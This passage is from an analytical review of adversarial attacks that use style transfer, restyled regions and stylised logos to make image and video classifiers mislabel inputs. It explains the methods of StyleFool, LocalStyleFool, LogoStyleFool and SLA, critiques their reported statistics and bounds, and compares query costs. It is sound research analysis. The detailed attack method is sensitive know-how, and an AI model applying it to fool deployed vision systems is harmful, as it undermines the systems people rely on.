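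The restyled region can lie outside the object, as a patch can. In one example, AdvCam restyled posters on a wall, and the classifier labelled the minivan parked in front of them "traffic light". As with patches, larger regions worked better. In tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels raised the success rate by up to 40 per cent, while raising λ added up to 20 per cent.

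Duan and colleagues showed successful attacks to 130 people, who called the AdvCam images "natural and realistic" 81 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a norm-bounded attack and 19 per cent for Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch. The participants saw no unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how close 81 per cent is to the score a genuine photograph would get. With AdvCam, the attacker has to choose the region and the style by hand.

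### STAR and attacks that carry over

AdvCam and the attacks by Bhattad and colleagues need a model's gradients. An attacker who can't get them from the target model can build the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers to the target. *STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, Financial Cryptography 2026) tries to make style attacks transfer more reliably. It attributes poor transfer to overfitting, which here means that the altered image exploits a quirk of the substitute model.

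STAR combines content, style, edge and smoothness losses with an adversarial loss, and it computes the adversarial loss in two loops. The inner loop looks for the small extra disturbance that most weakens the attack. The outer loop then alters the image so that it fools the substitute model despite that disturbance. If this succeeds, the attack should depend less on one model's exact decision boundary, the line where the label changes.

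The styles came from ten paintings, and the photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues report success rates of 99 per cent on the substitute model and 95 per cent on other models, 24 percentage points above an earlier style attack. The 95 per cent figure appears to include the substitute model. Without it, the average over the five other models is 94 per cent when the substitute is ResNet-50, and the lowest result is 84 per cent.

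The paper also reports a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73, where 1 means identical images, and a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.24, where 0 means identical. These figures need more caution, because the paper reports 0.83 and 0.17 for the same full method when comparing it with reduced versions. Its settings also limit every pixel change to 16/255. If that limit applied to the main results, STAR was a restricted attack in those tests, and its images could have picked up only a faint trace of each painting.

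### StyleFool: choosing the style image

StyleFool, which Cao and colleagues describe as the first style-transfer attack on video classifiers, chooses a style image, restyles the clip, and then searches for any further change needed to alter the label. They separated these steps because they found it hard to train on the style and attack losses together, as AdvCam does. On video, the two losses need very different learning rates and numbers of steps.

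The candidates are mostly frames from other real videos rather than paintings. The program reduces the clip's first frame to a few colour themes so that it can compare the clip's colours with theirs. It finds which of red, green and blue varies most across the frame, splits the pixels into two groups at the median of that colour, and repeats this on each group. The median colour of each final group is a theme. The program then places the themes in a cone where hue runs around the axis, saturation increases outwards and dark colours meet at the tip. Two near-black colours therefore count as similar whatever their hue.

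If φᵢ(x) is theme i of the clip and φⱼ(s) is theme j of a candidate, the chosen style image is

s* = arg min Σᵢⱼ ‖φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(s)‖,

with three themes on each side and therefore nine distances. This formula has an odd property, because it compares every theme with every other instead of pairing them up. Imagine that a clip's themes lie at 0, 10 and 20 on a line. A candidate with exactly the same themes gets a total of 80, but a plain image with all three themes at 10 gets 60 and wins. The rule can therefore prefer a dull image from the middle of the clip's palette to one with the same range of colours.

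For a targeted attack, the candidates come from the target class, and the program adds a test of how clearly the victim model recognises each one. It repeats the candidate to make a motionless clip and queries the model. If the top label is the target, the candidate's score is the model's confidence, and otherwise the score is 0. The choice becomes

s* = arg min [Σᵢⱼ ‖φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(s)‖ + μ(1 − score)].

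With the paper's weight μ, a difference of 0.1 in the score outweighs the largest possible difference in colour, so colour matters mainly when choosing between images that the model recognises about equally well. This stage takes around 300 queries, less than 1 per cent of the total.

### StyleFool: restyling and adjusting the clip

The program then restyles the clip by minimising a weighted sum of the content, style and smoothness losses over all frames, plus a temporal loss that penalises flicker between frames. This step requires no queries to the victim model, but takes 21 to 28 minutes.

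If the stylised clip still has the correct label in an untargeted attack, StyleFool looks for a small further change. Like the restricted black-box attacks, it estimates a gradient from noisy copies of the clip, here with a method called natural evolution strategies. The program adds each random noise pattern δᵢ in one query, subtracts it in another, and compares the results:

ĝ = (1/nσ) Σᵢ δᵢ [L(x + σδᵢ) − L(x − σδᵢ)].

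L is the loss, calculated from the model's output, that the attacker wants to reduce; σ is the strength of the noise; and n is the number of queries. Each noise pattern uses two queries, so the sum has n/2 terms. A pattern that changes the loss a lot gets a large weight, and the sign of that weight shows which direction along the pattern reduces the loss.

Suppose that a clip had only two values and that the true gradient, which the attacker cannot see, was (3, −1). The attacker tries δ₁ = (1, 0.5) and δ₂ = (0.5, −1). For small σ, the loss differs by 5σ between the added and subtracted versions of each pattern. With four queries, the estimate is

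ĝ = (1/4σ) × [5σ(1, 0.5) + 5σ(0.5, −1)] = (1.875, −0.625).

This estimate is shorter than the true gradient but points in exactly the same direction, because the two perpendicular patterns cover both dimensions. A real clip has hundreds of thousands of values and the attacker tries only a few dozen patterns per step, so each estimate is rough and the attack needs many steps.

After every step, the program pulls the clip back if it has moved too far from the stylised version. This reintroduces a small norm ball, centred on the stylised clip instead of the original. Like restricted targeted attacks, a targeted style-based attack starts outside the ball and moves into it. It starts from the video that supplied the style image.

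### Does the choice of style matter?

Cao and colleagues tested the selection rules against C3D on 25 clips from each of two datasets. Every attack succeeded within the query limit, so the rules can be compared only by the average number of queries they needed.

| Style chosen by | Targeted, UCF-101 | Targeted, HMDB-51 | Untargeted, UCF-101 | Untargeted, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 52,285 | 37,232 | 2,837 | 1,236 |
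| Colour closeness | 77,642 | 49,227 | 2,228 | 937 |
| Target-class confidence | 55,534 | 43,575 | not tested | not tested |
| Both criteria | 44,096 | 31,894 | not tested | not tested |

Targeted attacks on UCF-101 needed almost 50 per cent more queries when the style image was chosen by colour alone than when it was chosen at random. Cao and colleagues explain that a style with colours similar to the video's hardly changes the classifier's output. This is plausible, and the formula's tendency to select plain images may add to the problem. The researchers keep the colour rule because it makes the clip look better, and they report that randomly chosen styles produced strange colours and textures.

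According to the paper, target-class confidence reduces the number of queries, but used alone it required slightly more queries than random selection on both datasets. Only combining it with colour required fewer, by about 15 per cent. Colour alone also increased the number of queries, so it is unclear why using it to choose between images of similar confidence should reduce them.

The sample may be too small to show whether selecting by both criteria takes fewer queries than selecting at random. Individual attacks using both criteria took between 101 and 106,713 queries on UCF-101. In the main experiment, the same method averaged 65,066 queries against the same model on 100 clips from the same dataset. That differs from its average in this experiment by about 21,000 queries, much more than the gap of about 8,200 between random selection and both criteria. The paper's wording also suggests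 that each rule was tested on its own random sample of clips. However, the four rules ranked in the same order on both datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The finding that using colour alone takes more queries in targeted attacks looks more secure than the small advantage of using both criteria.

### Why does a new style change the label?

Restyling a clip may change its label because the style image adds features of its own class. A clip restyled with a frame from a swimming video, for example, would gain features of swimming. Another possible explanation is that classifiers fail whenever a clip looks very different from their training data, regardless of which image supplied the style.

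The results of the untargeted attacks support the idea of a general failure. Styling alone made C3D mislabel more than half of the UCF-101 clips, although StyleFool had chosen the styles only for their similar colours. C3D mislabels about 15 per cent of unaltered UCF-101 clips, so even if Cao and colleagues included those clips in the sample, styling must have changed the label of roughly a third of it. In a small pilot study of attacks without queries, about 75 per cent of stylised clips got a wrong label.

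However, a large change in appearance does not usually produce the particular label an attacker wants. Bhattad and colleagues tested an older attack that randomly shifts the hue and saturation of a photograph. They call its untargeted success rate non-trivial, but the attack produced the chosen label in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

The colours that attacks find without being told which to use suggest that style changes import features of the target class. When Bhattad and colleagues let the colouring network change freely, pictures aimed at "golf cart" turned green, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. In StyleFool's targeted attacks, too, styling raised the model's confidence in the target class, though often not enough to make it the top label.

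The experiments with random styles are weaker evidence against imported features than they seem, because the "random" styles were probably random frames from the target class. A targeted StyleFool attack starts from the video that supplied the style image, and that video must already have the target label. Bhattad and colleagues did use textures from unrelated images and still reached their targets, though with more visible artefacts. But their method also pushes the picture directly towards the target label, so the texture did not have to change the label on its own.

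Cao and colleagues also argue that style features matter because reducing the style loss is mathematically equivalent to reducing a standard measure of distance between two collections of feature vectors, so the stylised clip comes to resemble the style image in ways that different networks should share. To test this, they attacked C3D starting from clips that a norm-bounded attack had prepared against I3D, instead of from stylised clips. The average number of queries for targeted attacks on UCF-101 doubled from 65,066 to 130,116. This shows that styling is a good starting point, but not why, because the stylised clips had also changed far more than the norm-bounded ones.

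The two explanations probably apply to different attacks. A general shift in appearance is often enough to lose the correct label, but reaching a chosen label requires something that resembles the target, which can come from the style image or the search that follows. A cleaner test would restyle the same clips with images from many classes at equal colour distance, count how often the wrong label matched the style image's class, and use simple blurring or tinting as a control. StyleFool's published results don't include the wrong labels or such a control.

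### Are classifiers biased towards texture?

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued for a more specific reason, which is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. These networks classify an image by sliding small filters over it and combining the results. The researchers used style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. If this is right, a style attack replaces the evidence that the classifier uses and keeps the evidence that people use. Bhattad and colleagues cite the finding in support of their texture attack.

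Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that style transfer carries over colour and fragments of outline as well as texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

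Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time instead of making them compete. A filter smoothed away fine texture but kept edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people and a range of classifiers then sorted 800 images into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

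| Viewer | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy when a filter reduced fine texture, but almost three-quarters when shuffling broke up the small parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the filter removed only part of the texture, and shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. A ResNet-50 had also already classified most of the images with great confidence, which may make networks look more robust than they are on ordinary pictures.

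These results do not rule out texture as the reason style attacks work, because removing a texture is different from adding a foreign one. A classifier may correctly label a smoothed picture of a cat and still label a cat "elephant" when elephant skin covers the frame. Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that a model can prefer a cue because it is prominent, without depending on it. They criticise the older experiment for its uneven spread of texture, but that unevenness is useful to an attacker, because a style attack also covers the background.

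Their criticism also suggests that, if style transfer carries over fragments of outline and networks depend heavily on local shape, those fragments may cause some of the effect that earlier papers attributed to texture. This is possible because the Gram matrix discards where a feature occurs but keeps what kind of feature it is, such as a patch of colour or the curve of a wheel.

It is also uncertain how far findings about photographs apply to C3D and I3D, whose filters extend over time. Burgert and colleagues found that reliance on a cue varied with the subject matter, with classifiers of satellite and aerial images depending much more on texture and several medical classifiers on colour. They did not test video, but their method would be easy to adapt by applying the same smoothing or shuffling to every frame of a UCF-101 clip and measuring how much accuracy C3D loses.

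## Can a style change be confined to part of the frame?

Two attacks from 2024 limit the style change to part of the frame. This is meant to avoid the odd colours of a fully restyled frame while being less obtrusive than a patch. LocalStyleFool restyles some of the objects and surfaces already in the clip. LogoStyleFool adds a small logo, usually near a corner, and restyles only the logo. Unlike AdvCam, both are black-box and choose the area automatically.

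### Choosing regions to restyle

In LocalStyleFool, Cao and colleagues first divide the opening frame into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the separate objects and surfaces in a picture. Classifiers such as C3D and I3D take very small frames, which proved hard to segment in a pilot study, so the program restyles the clip at its original resolution and shrinks it afterwards.

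To decide which regions matter, the attacker would like to look inside the victim model, but can't. The program uses an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, as a stand-in and applies Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of a picture raise the score of a given class. For each feature map Fᵏ in a late layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight wₖ. The heatmap is then

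H = max(0, Σₖ wₖFᵏ).

The program adds up the heatmap values inside each region p and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This gives L_grad(p). It rescales the regions' areas in the same way to get L_area(p), and ranks the regions by

L_total(p) = (1 − α) L_grad(p) + α L_area(p),

where α sets how much area counts. Starting at the top of the ranking, it takes regions until their combined area passes a minimum share μ of the segmented area.

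Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clip shows someone throwing a javelin, and that α and μ are both one half.

| Region | Share of frame | L_grad | L_area | L_total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrower | 12% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Grass | 42% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Stands | 32% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Javelin | 2% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Sky | 12% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The thrower and the grass together cover 54 per cent, so the program stops there. Ranking by area alone would select the grass and the stands and leave the thrower unchanged. Ranking by Grad-CAM alone would also select the javelin, which takes a lot of work to restyle and is too small to have much effect.

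The two criteria overlap more than they appear to in the formula. L_grad is a total rather than an average, so a large region can score well even if no part of it is very important. The stand-in model is an image classifier that receives only the first frame, so its heatmap can't show which movements matter. Cao and colleagues justify using one frame by saying that short clips of a single action change little from frame to frame.

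### Matching styles to regions

For a targeted attack, the styles come from the target-class video that the victim model recognises with the highest confidence. For an untargeted attack, they come from a random video of another class. The program segments and ranks the first frame of this video in the same way, and then pairs the regions by rank. The top region of the original clip takes its style from the top region of the second video, and so on down the list. The style loss compares each pair separately:

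L_style = Σₖ Σₚ ‖Gₖ,ₚ(s) − Gₖ,ₚ(x′)‖² / Cₖ²,

where Gₖ,ₚ is the Gram matrix for layer k, calculated only from the features inside region p. StyleFool used one Gram matrix per layer for the whole frame, which mixed the colours of every object together.

Pairing by rank doesn't guarantee that the colours will suit the object. If the thrower comes first in one ranking and a swimming pool comes first in the other, the thrower takes on the colours of water. An additional "realistic" loss penalises distortions that would look wrong in a photograph, but it doesn't encode which colours skin can have.

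The Track Anything Model follows the chosen regions through the clip, and each region keeps the same style. Finally, the program makes small pixel changes with the same noise-based search as StyleFool until the label is wrong. The published algorithm does not pass the outlines of the regions to this last step, so the pixel changes apparently cover the whole frame, even though the restyling is local.

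Different styles in neighbouring regions can also leave a visible seam, which Cao and colleagues suggest a defender could look for. Segmentation also has limits, even in recent style transfer unrelated to attacks. *RegionRoute* (2026) describes a diffusion model (a network that builds pictures by gradually removing noise) that learns to apply a style to one object without an outline from the user. Very small, partly hidden or ambiguous objects remain difficult for this model. It takes its styles from text, whereas LocalStyleFool uses example images from the target class.

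### Does the choice of region matter?

Cao and colleagues tested the ranking on 50 UCF-101 clips, with C3D as the victim model. They compared the combined criterion with area alone, Grad-CAM alone and a random choice of regions. With area alone, the attack needed over 12 per cent more queries on average. Cao and colleagues explain that the largest regions may miss the parts of the clip that dominate the classifier's decision.

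This is plausible, but the difference is small compared with the variation between clips. In the main experiment, targeted attacks on the same model and dataset took from 1,274 to 215,932 queries, so a few difficult clips could shift an average over 50 clips by 12 per cent. The paper gives no query counts for the other two versions, but reports that colours and textures tended to look unnatural and that attacks sometimes failed when Grad-CAM picked very small regions. It illustrates this with a single clip, in which the full method makes a playing field look merely renovated.

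### Adding a logo with a borrowed style

LogoStyleFool, which Cao and colleagues published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2024, does not restyle the clip's own objects. Its first stage creates a set of style images. Each starts as a small image of random colours, which the program alters until the victim model assigns the target label to an enlarged version. The changes can be any size because viewers never see this image. The result is an abstract pattern that the model classifies as, say, archery, whereas StyleFool and LocalStyleFool take their styles from real videos.

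The alterations follow SimBA, a method from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds a small amount of it to the image. If this moves the score the right way, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, it picks another direction. The directions are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so one step never cancels another.

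A direction can be a single colour value in one pixel or a cosine wave across the whole picture. Guo and colleagues found low-frequency waves particularly effective. In 98 per cent of cases, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the true label's score, compared with 73 per cent for single pixels. Untargeted attacks on photographs took a median of 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. But about 2.5 per cent of targeted attacks with waves failed after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version eventually succeeded on every image.

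In LogoStyleFool's second stage, a reinforcement-learning agent of the kind used in the comment attack chooses the logo, its horizontal and vertical position, its size, and the style image to apply. The logos come from a public collection of more than 600,000. Cao and colleagues remove those with transparent or large white areas, because style transfer tends to produce odd colours there. They found that logos with lettering usually looked most natural after restyling, perhaps because letters have simple outlines and often only one colour.

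### The reward and its two penalties

For a targeted attack, the agent's reward is

R = log p(yₜ | xₛ) − μₐA − μ_d d,

where xₛ is the clip with the stylised logo, p(yₜ | xₛ) is the model's score for the target label, A is the logo's area in pixels, and d is the shortest distance from a corner of the logo to the matching corner of the frame. The coefficients μₐ and μ_d set the price of a large logo and of one far from a corner. An untargeted attack replaces the first term with log(1 − p(y₀ | xₛ)), as in the comment attack.

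Take two placements, with invented coefficients μₐ = 0.002 and μ_d = 0.05.

| Placement | Target score | Logarithm | Area penalty | Distance penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels, 40 pixels from a corner | 0.030 | −3.51 | 2.05 | 2.00 | −7.56 |
| 24 by 24 pixels, 5 pixels from a corner | 0.004 | −5.52 | 1.15 | 0.25 | −6.92 |

The small corner logo gives the agent a higher reward, although the larger logo's target score is more than seven times as high. Without only the area penalty, the larger logo would have the higher reward, at −5.51 against −5.77. Without only the distance penalty, its lead would be greater, at −5.56 against −6.67. With these penalty weights, moving a logo 10 pixels closer to a corner raises the reward as much as multiplying the target score by about 1.6.

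The targeted reward seems to conflict with the paper's assumptions. Cao and colleagues say that the attacker sees only the top label and its score, but the reward uses p(yₜ | xₛ), the target label's score, which the attacker can't see until the target becomes the top label. StyleFool avoided this problem by starting from a video that already had the target label. LogoStyleFool starts from the original clip, so its targeted version appears to need scores for labels below the top one.

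In tests with C3D and UCF-101, Cao and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time. Without the area penalty, the mean logo area in targeted attacks rose from 646.7 to 976.8 pixels, or from about 5 to 8 per cent of the 112 by 112 pixel frame. The search allowed only logos from 24 by 24 to 32 by 32 pixels (576 to 1,024 pixels in area), so the agent stayed close to the smallest size with the penalty and close to the largest without it.

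Without the distance penalty, the mean distance from a corner rose from 13.6 to 37.1 pixels. Logos of these sizes, placed at random, would be about 31 to 33 pixels from the nearest corner on average. The agent therefore placed them slightly closer to the centre than random placement would. As Cao and colleagues say, a logo there can hide the action. In untargeted attacks, the area rose similarly from 733.3 to 894.0 pixels, and the distance from 11.7 to 35.2 pixels.

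Small corner logos also made the attack harder. With both the area and distance penalties, about 9 per cent of clips had the target label after the second stage, compared with 17 per cent without the area penalty and 19 per cent without the distance penalty. Untargeted attacks needed about 3,300 queries on average with both penalties and about 540 without the area penalty.

### How far can the last stage change the clip?

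Most targeted attacks still fail after the second stage, so a third stage changes the pixels inside the logo. The program looks for a change δ that brings x* + M × δ closer to the target label, where x* is the clip with the chosen logo and M is a mask that is 1 inside the logo and 0 elsewhere. It takes steps of size η along SimBA's cosine waves, but goes through them several times, because targeted success was 27 per cent with a single round, against 49 per cent for the full attack with an ℓ∞ limit.

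Cao and colleagues state two limits on the result after K steps, where d is now the number of values in the whole video:

‖M × δ‖∞ ≤ ερ√min(K, d)

‖M × δ‖₂ ≤ ηρ√min(K, d).

Here ε is the attack's ℓ∞ limit and ρ is the square root of the share of the frame that the logo covers. In the 16-frame clip from the first section, d is 602,112, about twice the attack's query limit, so the minimum is K. According to the paper, these bounds ensure that the video looks natural and stays consistent over time.

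The second bound is based on an argument by Guo and colleagues. The steps are at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras's theorem, and K steps of length η produce a combined change of length at most η√K. LogoStyleFool may use the same direction more than once, so its version also requires that repeated steps along one direction never produce a net change of more than η.

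The paper's proof reaches η√min(K, d) in this way and then inserts ρ, with only the remark that the mask consists of zeros and ones. Such a mask can't make the change longer, but it doesn't necessarily shorten it by a factor of ρ. It would if the change were spread evenly over the frame, but waves can add up in one place and cancel out in another.

The paper's limit can fail in a frame with only two values. The two cosine directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and one step of length η along each gives a total change of (√2η, 0). If the logo covers the first value, ρ is √½ and the paper's limit is η × √½ × √2 = η. The actual change inside the logo is √2η, about 41 per cent more. Guo and colleagues' limit, η√2, still holds.

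For a logo that covers 5 per cent of the frame, leaving out ρ makes the limit about 4.4 times larger. The paper's measurements are also evidence against including ρ. On average, the third stage changed the clip by an ℓ2 distance of 10.89 in targeted attacks and 1.17 in untargeted ones. With the paper's step size and its average logo area and query count for C3D on UCF-101, the stated bound is about 7, which is less than 10.89. Without ρ, it is about 31. This isn't conclusive because the reported average may include failed attacks, which run for many more steps.

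The ℓ∞ bound, ερ√K, has a similar gap because it doesn't follow from either reading of the clipping step. If the program clips the total change to ±ε after every step, no value can change by more than ε, and no theorem is needed. If it clips each step separately, as the paper's formula is written, K steps could add up to Kε. After 10,000 steps with a typical logo, ερ√K equals 23ε, which is much looser than the ±ε limit in the attack.

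Even a correct version of these bounds would cover only δ, the change made after the program has added the logo. The total change from the original clip is

(x* − x) + M × δ,

and neither theorem limits the first part. In the first section's example, altering 5 per cent of the values by 0.5 produced an ℓ2 change of about 87. If a logo has roughly that effect, the third stage's 10.89 is a modest addition to a large change that the bounds ignore. Inside the logo, the addition may not look small. Spread evenly over a logo of average size, it amounts to about 16 steps per value on the 255-step colour scale, twice the strength of the faint noise in that example.

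### Squares instead of waves

Tang and colleagues later developed LogoStyleFool into the Stylized Logo Attack (SLA). SLA keeps the agent, its five choices and its reward, but replaces SimBA with square-shaped random search in the first and third stages.

The squares come from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). At each step, the attack picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by a fixed amount, and keeps the result if the loss falls. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares partly because the filters in image classifiers are also small blocks. On ImageNet, their untargeted ℓ∞ attack needed between a third and a little over half as many queries as the best earlier attack.

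Attacks with orthogonal steps, like SimBA, can waste queries because each step is small and no later step overlaps with it, so the attack can't undo a poor one. Squares do overlap, so a later square can partly reverse an earlier one. This criticism of orthogonal steps applies less to LogoStyleFool's third stage, which can return to a direction in a later round.

SLA tests each square both lighter and darker, and keeps the better version if it improves the score. In the first stage, all three colour channels change by the same amount, while Square Attack chooses the sign for each channel separately. In Tang and colleagues' tests with C3D on UCF-101, the third stage of a targeted attack took about 5,800 queries, against about 18,900 for LogoStyleFool. They attribute the improvement to the larger area changed at each step and to better starting points from the first two stages. When they chose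 the direction of each change at random instead of following the score, the third stage needed 54.5 per cent more queries.

The next table shows how often targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 clips succeeded when each team changed one part of its method. The LogoStyleFool column uses the ℓ∞ version, which best fits the paper's own comparisons.

| Version | LogoStyleFool | SLA |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 49% | 65% |
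| Random style images | 29% | 31% |
| Style images started from one plain colour | 32% | 36% |
| Style images started from vertical stripes | not tested | 49% |
| No area penalty | 55% | 58% |
| No distance penalty | 53% | 62% |

The stripes came from Square Attack, which starts from stripes one pixel wide because image classifiers are especially sensitive to them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the stripes failed here because videos have many more dimensions than images. Another possible reason is that SLA draws the stripes on a small style image and then enlarges it, which makes them wider.

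Removing a penalty raised LogoStyleFool's final success rate and lowered SLA's, but only by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is weak evidence about whether small corner logos reduce success. The effect on placement was clearer. Without the distance penalty, SLA's logos in targeted attacks were 35.4 pixels from a corner instead of 8.8. The paper also reports that their mean area rose from 853.0 to 917.1 pixels without the area penalty, but the 853.0 figure is doubtful because it equals 6.8 per cent of the frame, while the main results give 4.9 per cent, or about 610 pixels, for the same attack. If 610 is right, the area penalty had about as much effect in SLA as in LogoStyleFool.

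SLA keeps its logo in one place throughout the clip, even when the scene moves. Tang and colleagues say this saves queries and makes the attack more stable. They suggest a future version could attach the logo to a person's clothes and follow the person's movements, which would make it more like LocalStyleFool, which tracks regions.

### Is the result still a style attack?

After a style change, a viewer can still see what was in the altered area, whereas a patch replaces that content. This difference is a practical way to tell the two classes apart.

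By this test, LocalStyleFool is a style attack, because it changes the colours of the thrower and the grass field but not what they are. Like a patch attack, it has to choose which part of the frame to alter, and a poor choice wastes queries. AdvCam's user picks a style that suits the scene, whereas LocalStyleFool uses whatever style the target-class video contains.

LogoStyleFool and SLA are patch attacks, and Tang and colleagues call SLA a "style-transfer-based patch attack". In both attacks, the content loss preserves the shape of the logo rather than anything in the original clip, and the logo replaces whatever was behind it. The action stays recognisable because the two penalties, rather than style transfer, keep the logo small and close to a corner.

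The style images help these patches reach a chosen label. When the teams used random style images, targeted success fell by 20 percentage points in LogoStyleFool and 34 in SLA. These effects are much clearer than any from choosing styles in StyleFool, and they support the idea that a style can carry features of the target class. In untargeted attacks, the first stage made almost no difference, because almost any pattern of random colours gets some label other than the true one, so the first random image was nearly always good enough. Skipping the stage left LogoStyleFool's untargeted success rate almost unchanged and cut its average number of queries from about 3,300 to 1,200.

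In targeted attacks, styling alone rarely produces the target label. About 9 per cent of clips had that label before LogoStyleFool's third stage, and just over 8 per cent had it after restyling alone in LocalStyleFool. Most of the targeted successes therefore depended on the pixel search that followed. This search may also work on a patch without a style. Cao and colleagues report that patches of random colours, with no logo and the same occluded area, fooled the classifier more often than LogoStyleFool did, though they looked much less natural.

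Neither team tested a logo placed by the same agent and altered by the same pixel search, but without style transfer. Their versions with random style images still restyled the logo, so the results show that a target-class pattern works better than a random one, but not whether either works better than the logo's original colours.

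## Which approach fools the model more often, and at what cost in queries?

The LocalStyleFool paper provides the most direct test of patches against styles. Cao and colleagues attacked the same video classifiers with STDE, which pastes windows from a second video over some frames, and with two style attacks, StyleFool and LocalStyleFool. All three fooled the classifiers on every clip in both targeted and untargeted attacks, so their results differ only in the average number of queries.

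| Dataset and model | STDE, targeted | StyleFool, targeted | LocalStyleFool, targeted | STDE, untargeted | StyleFool, untargeted | LocalStyleFool, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 2,910 | 73,104 | 70,425 | 2,820 | 3,676 | 3,575 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 1,653 | 32,074 | 33,472 | 1,532 | 6,557 | 7,052 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 2,165 | 38,804 | 41,833 | 1,849 | 2,032 | 2,438 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 1,623 | 24,078 | 23,174 | 1,835 | 2,290 | 1,614 |
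| Kinetics-700, R3D | 8,731 | 19,204 | 17,098 | 1,810 | 724 | 598 |
| Kinetics-700, I3D | 15,651 | 24,573 | 25,307 | 3,205 | 1,536 | 1,298 |

In targeted attacks, patches always needed fewer queries than style changes. StyleFool took 15 to 25 times as many as STDE on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, but only about twice as many on Kinetics-700. The gap was much smaller in untargeted attacks, and on Kinetics-700 the order reversed, with LocalStyleFool needing a third as many queries as STDE against R3D.

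The reversal occurs because restyling alone changed R3D's label on 81.3 per cent of the Kinetics-700 clips, using one query for each. For the overall average to be 598, the remaining clips must have averaged about 3,200 queries. STDE has to test a whole population of candidates before it can finish, and it never took fewer than 16 queries. However, some of the one-query successes may have needed no attack, because R3D already mislabels more than a third of unaltered clips.

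Cao and colleagues suggest that restyling a clip at high resolution, before shrinking it, makes the attack more efficient. This can explain only a small part of the drop in targeted queries on Kinetics-700, since StyleFool restyles the shrunken clip and its average query counts fell almost as much. The switch from C3D to R3D as the target model may explain more of the drop.

The table doesn't show a clear difference between the two style attacks. Their average query counts for targeted attacks differ by at most 11 per cent in any row. StyleFool's average for C3D on UCF-101 differed by about as much between papers, with 65,066 queries in the original and 73,104 here.

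### What the query counts measure

STDE and the targeted version of StyleFool both start from a target video, a clip that already has the label the attacker wants, so they use their queries to make the result acceptable. STDE shrinks the windows through which the target video shows, while StyleFool moves the target video towards the stylised clip until no value differs between the two by more than a fixed limit.

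The number of queries depends on where each team decided to stop. Cao and colleagues ran STDE and StyleFool with default settings, and their tables don't include the area that STDE's patches covered. In the original STDE tests on the same dataset and type of model, Jiang and colleagues report 2,700 queries and patches that covered 18.7 per cent of the video. If they had required smaller patches, the attack might have failed on some clips.

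Untargeted StyleFool starts from the stylised clip and stops as soon as the label is wrong, so its query count measures how hard it was to fool the model. In the untargeted columns, STDE's figures also include the queries used to shrink the patches, whereas the style attacks do no comparable work once the label has changed.

Query counts also vary widely around the averages. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the hardest clip took STDE 5,684 queries and StyleFool 273,446, close to the limit of 300,000. Jiang and colleagues allowed only 50,000 queries for a targeted attack. Under that limit, StyleFool's fooling rate would have been below 100 per cent.

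The query count doesn't include computing done on the attacker's own machine, such as the restyling in StyleFool. Patch attacks also differ in the local computing resources they need. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, STDE used about one-seventh as much memory as the bullet-screen comment attack for the same number of queries.

### StyleFool with a looser limit

In the StyleFool paper, Cao and colleagues measured how the stopping point of the final stage affects the number of queries. They varied the largest difference that this stage may leave between the stylised clip and the finished one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The default of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the usual 255-step colour scale, and 0.20 is 51 steps. The table gives the average number of queries against C3D. Every attack succeeded at every setting.

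| Allowed change | Targeted, UCF-101 | Targeted, HMDB-51 | Untargeted, UCF-101 | Untargeted, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65,066 | 35,232 | 3,811 | 1,526 |
| 0.10 | 25,054 | 15,240 | 1,348 | 620 |
| 0.15 | 12,297 | 6,490 | 1,155 | 457 |
| 0.20 | 6,553 | 2,202 | 813 | 415 |

Loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.20 cut the average number of queries for a targeted attack to a tenth on UCF-101 and a sixteenth on HMDB-51. Much of the reduction came from the first step, from 0.05 to 0.10. On UCF-101, that step cut the average by about 40,000 queries, compared with fewer than 6,000 for the step from 0.15 to 0.20.

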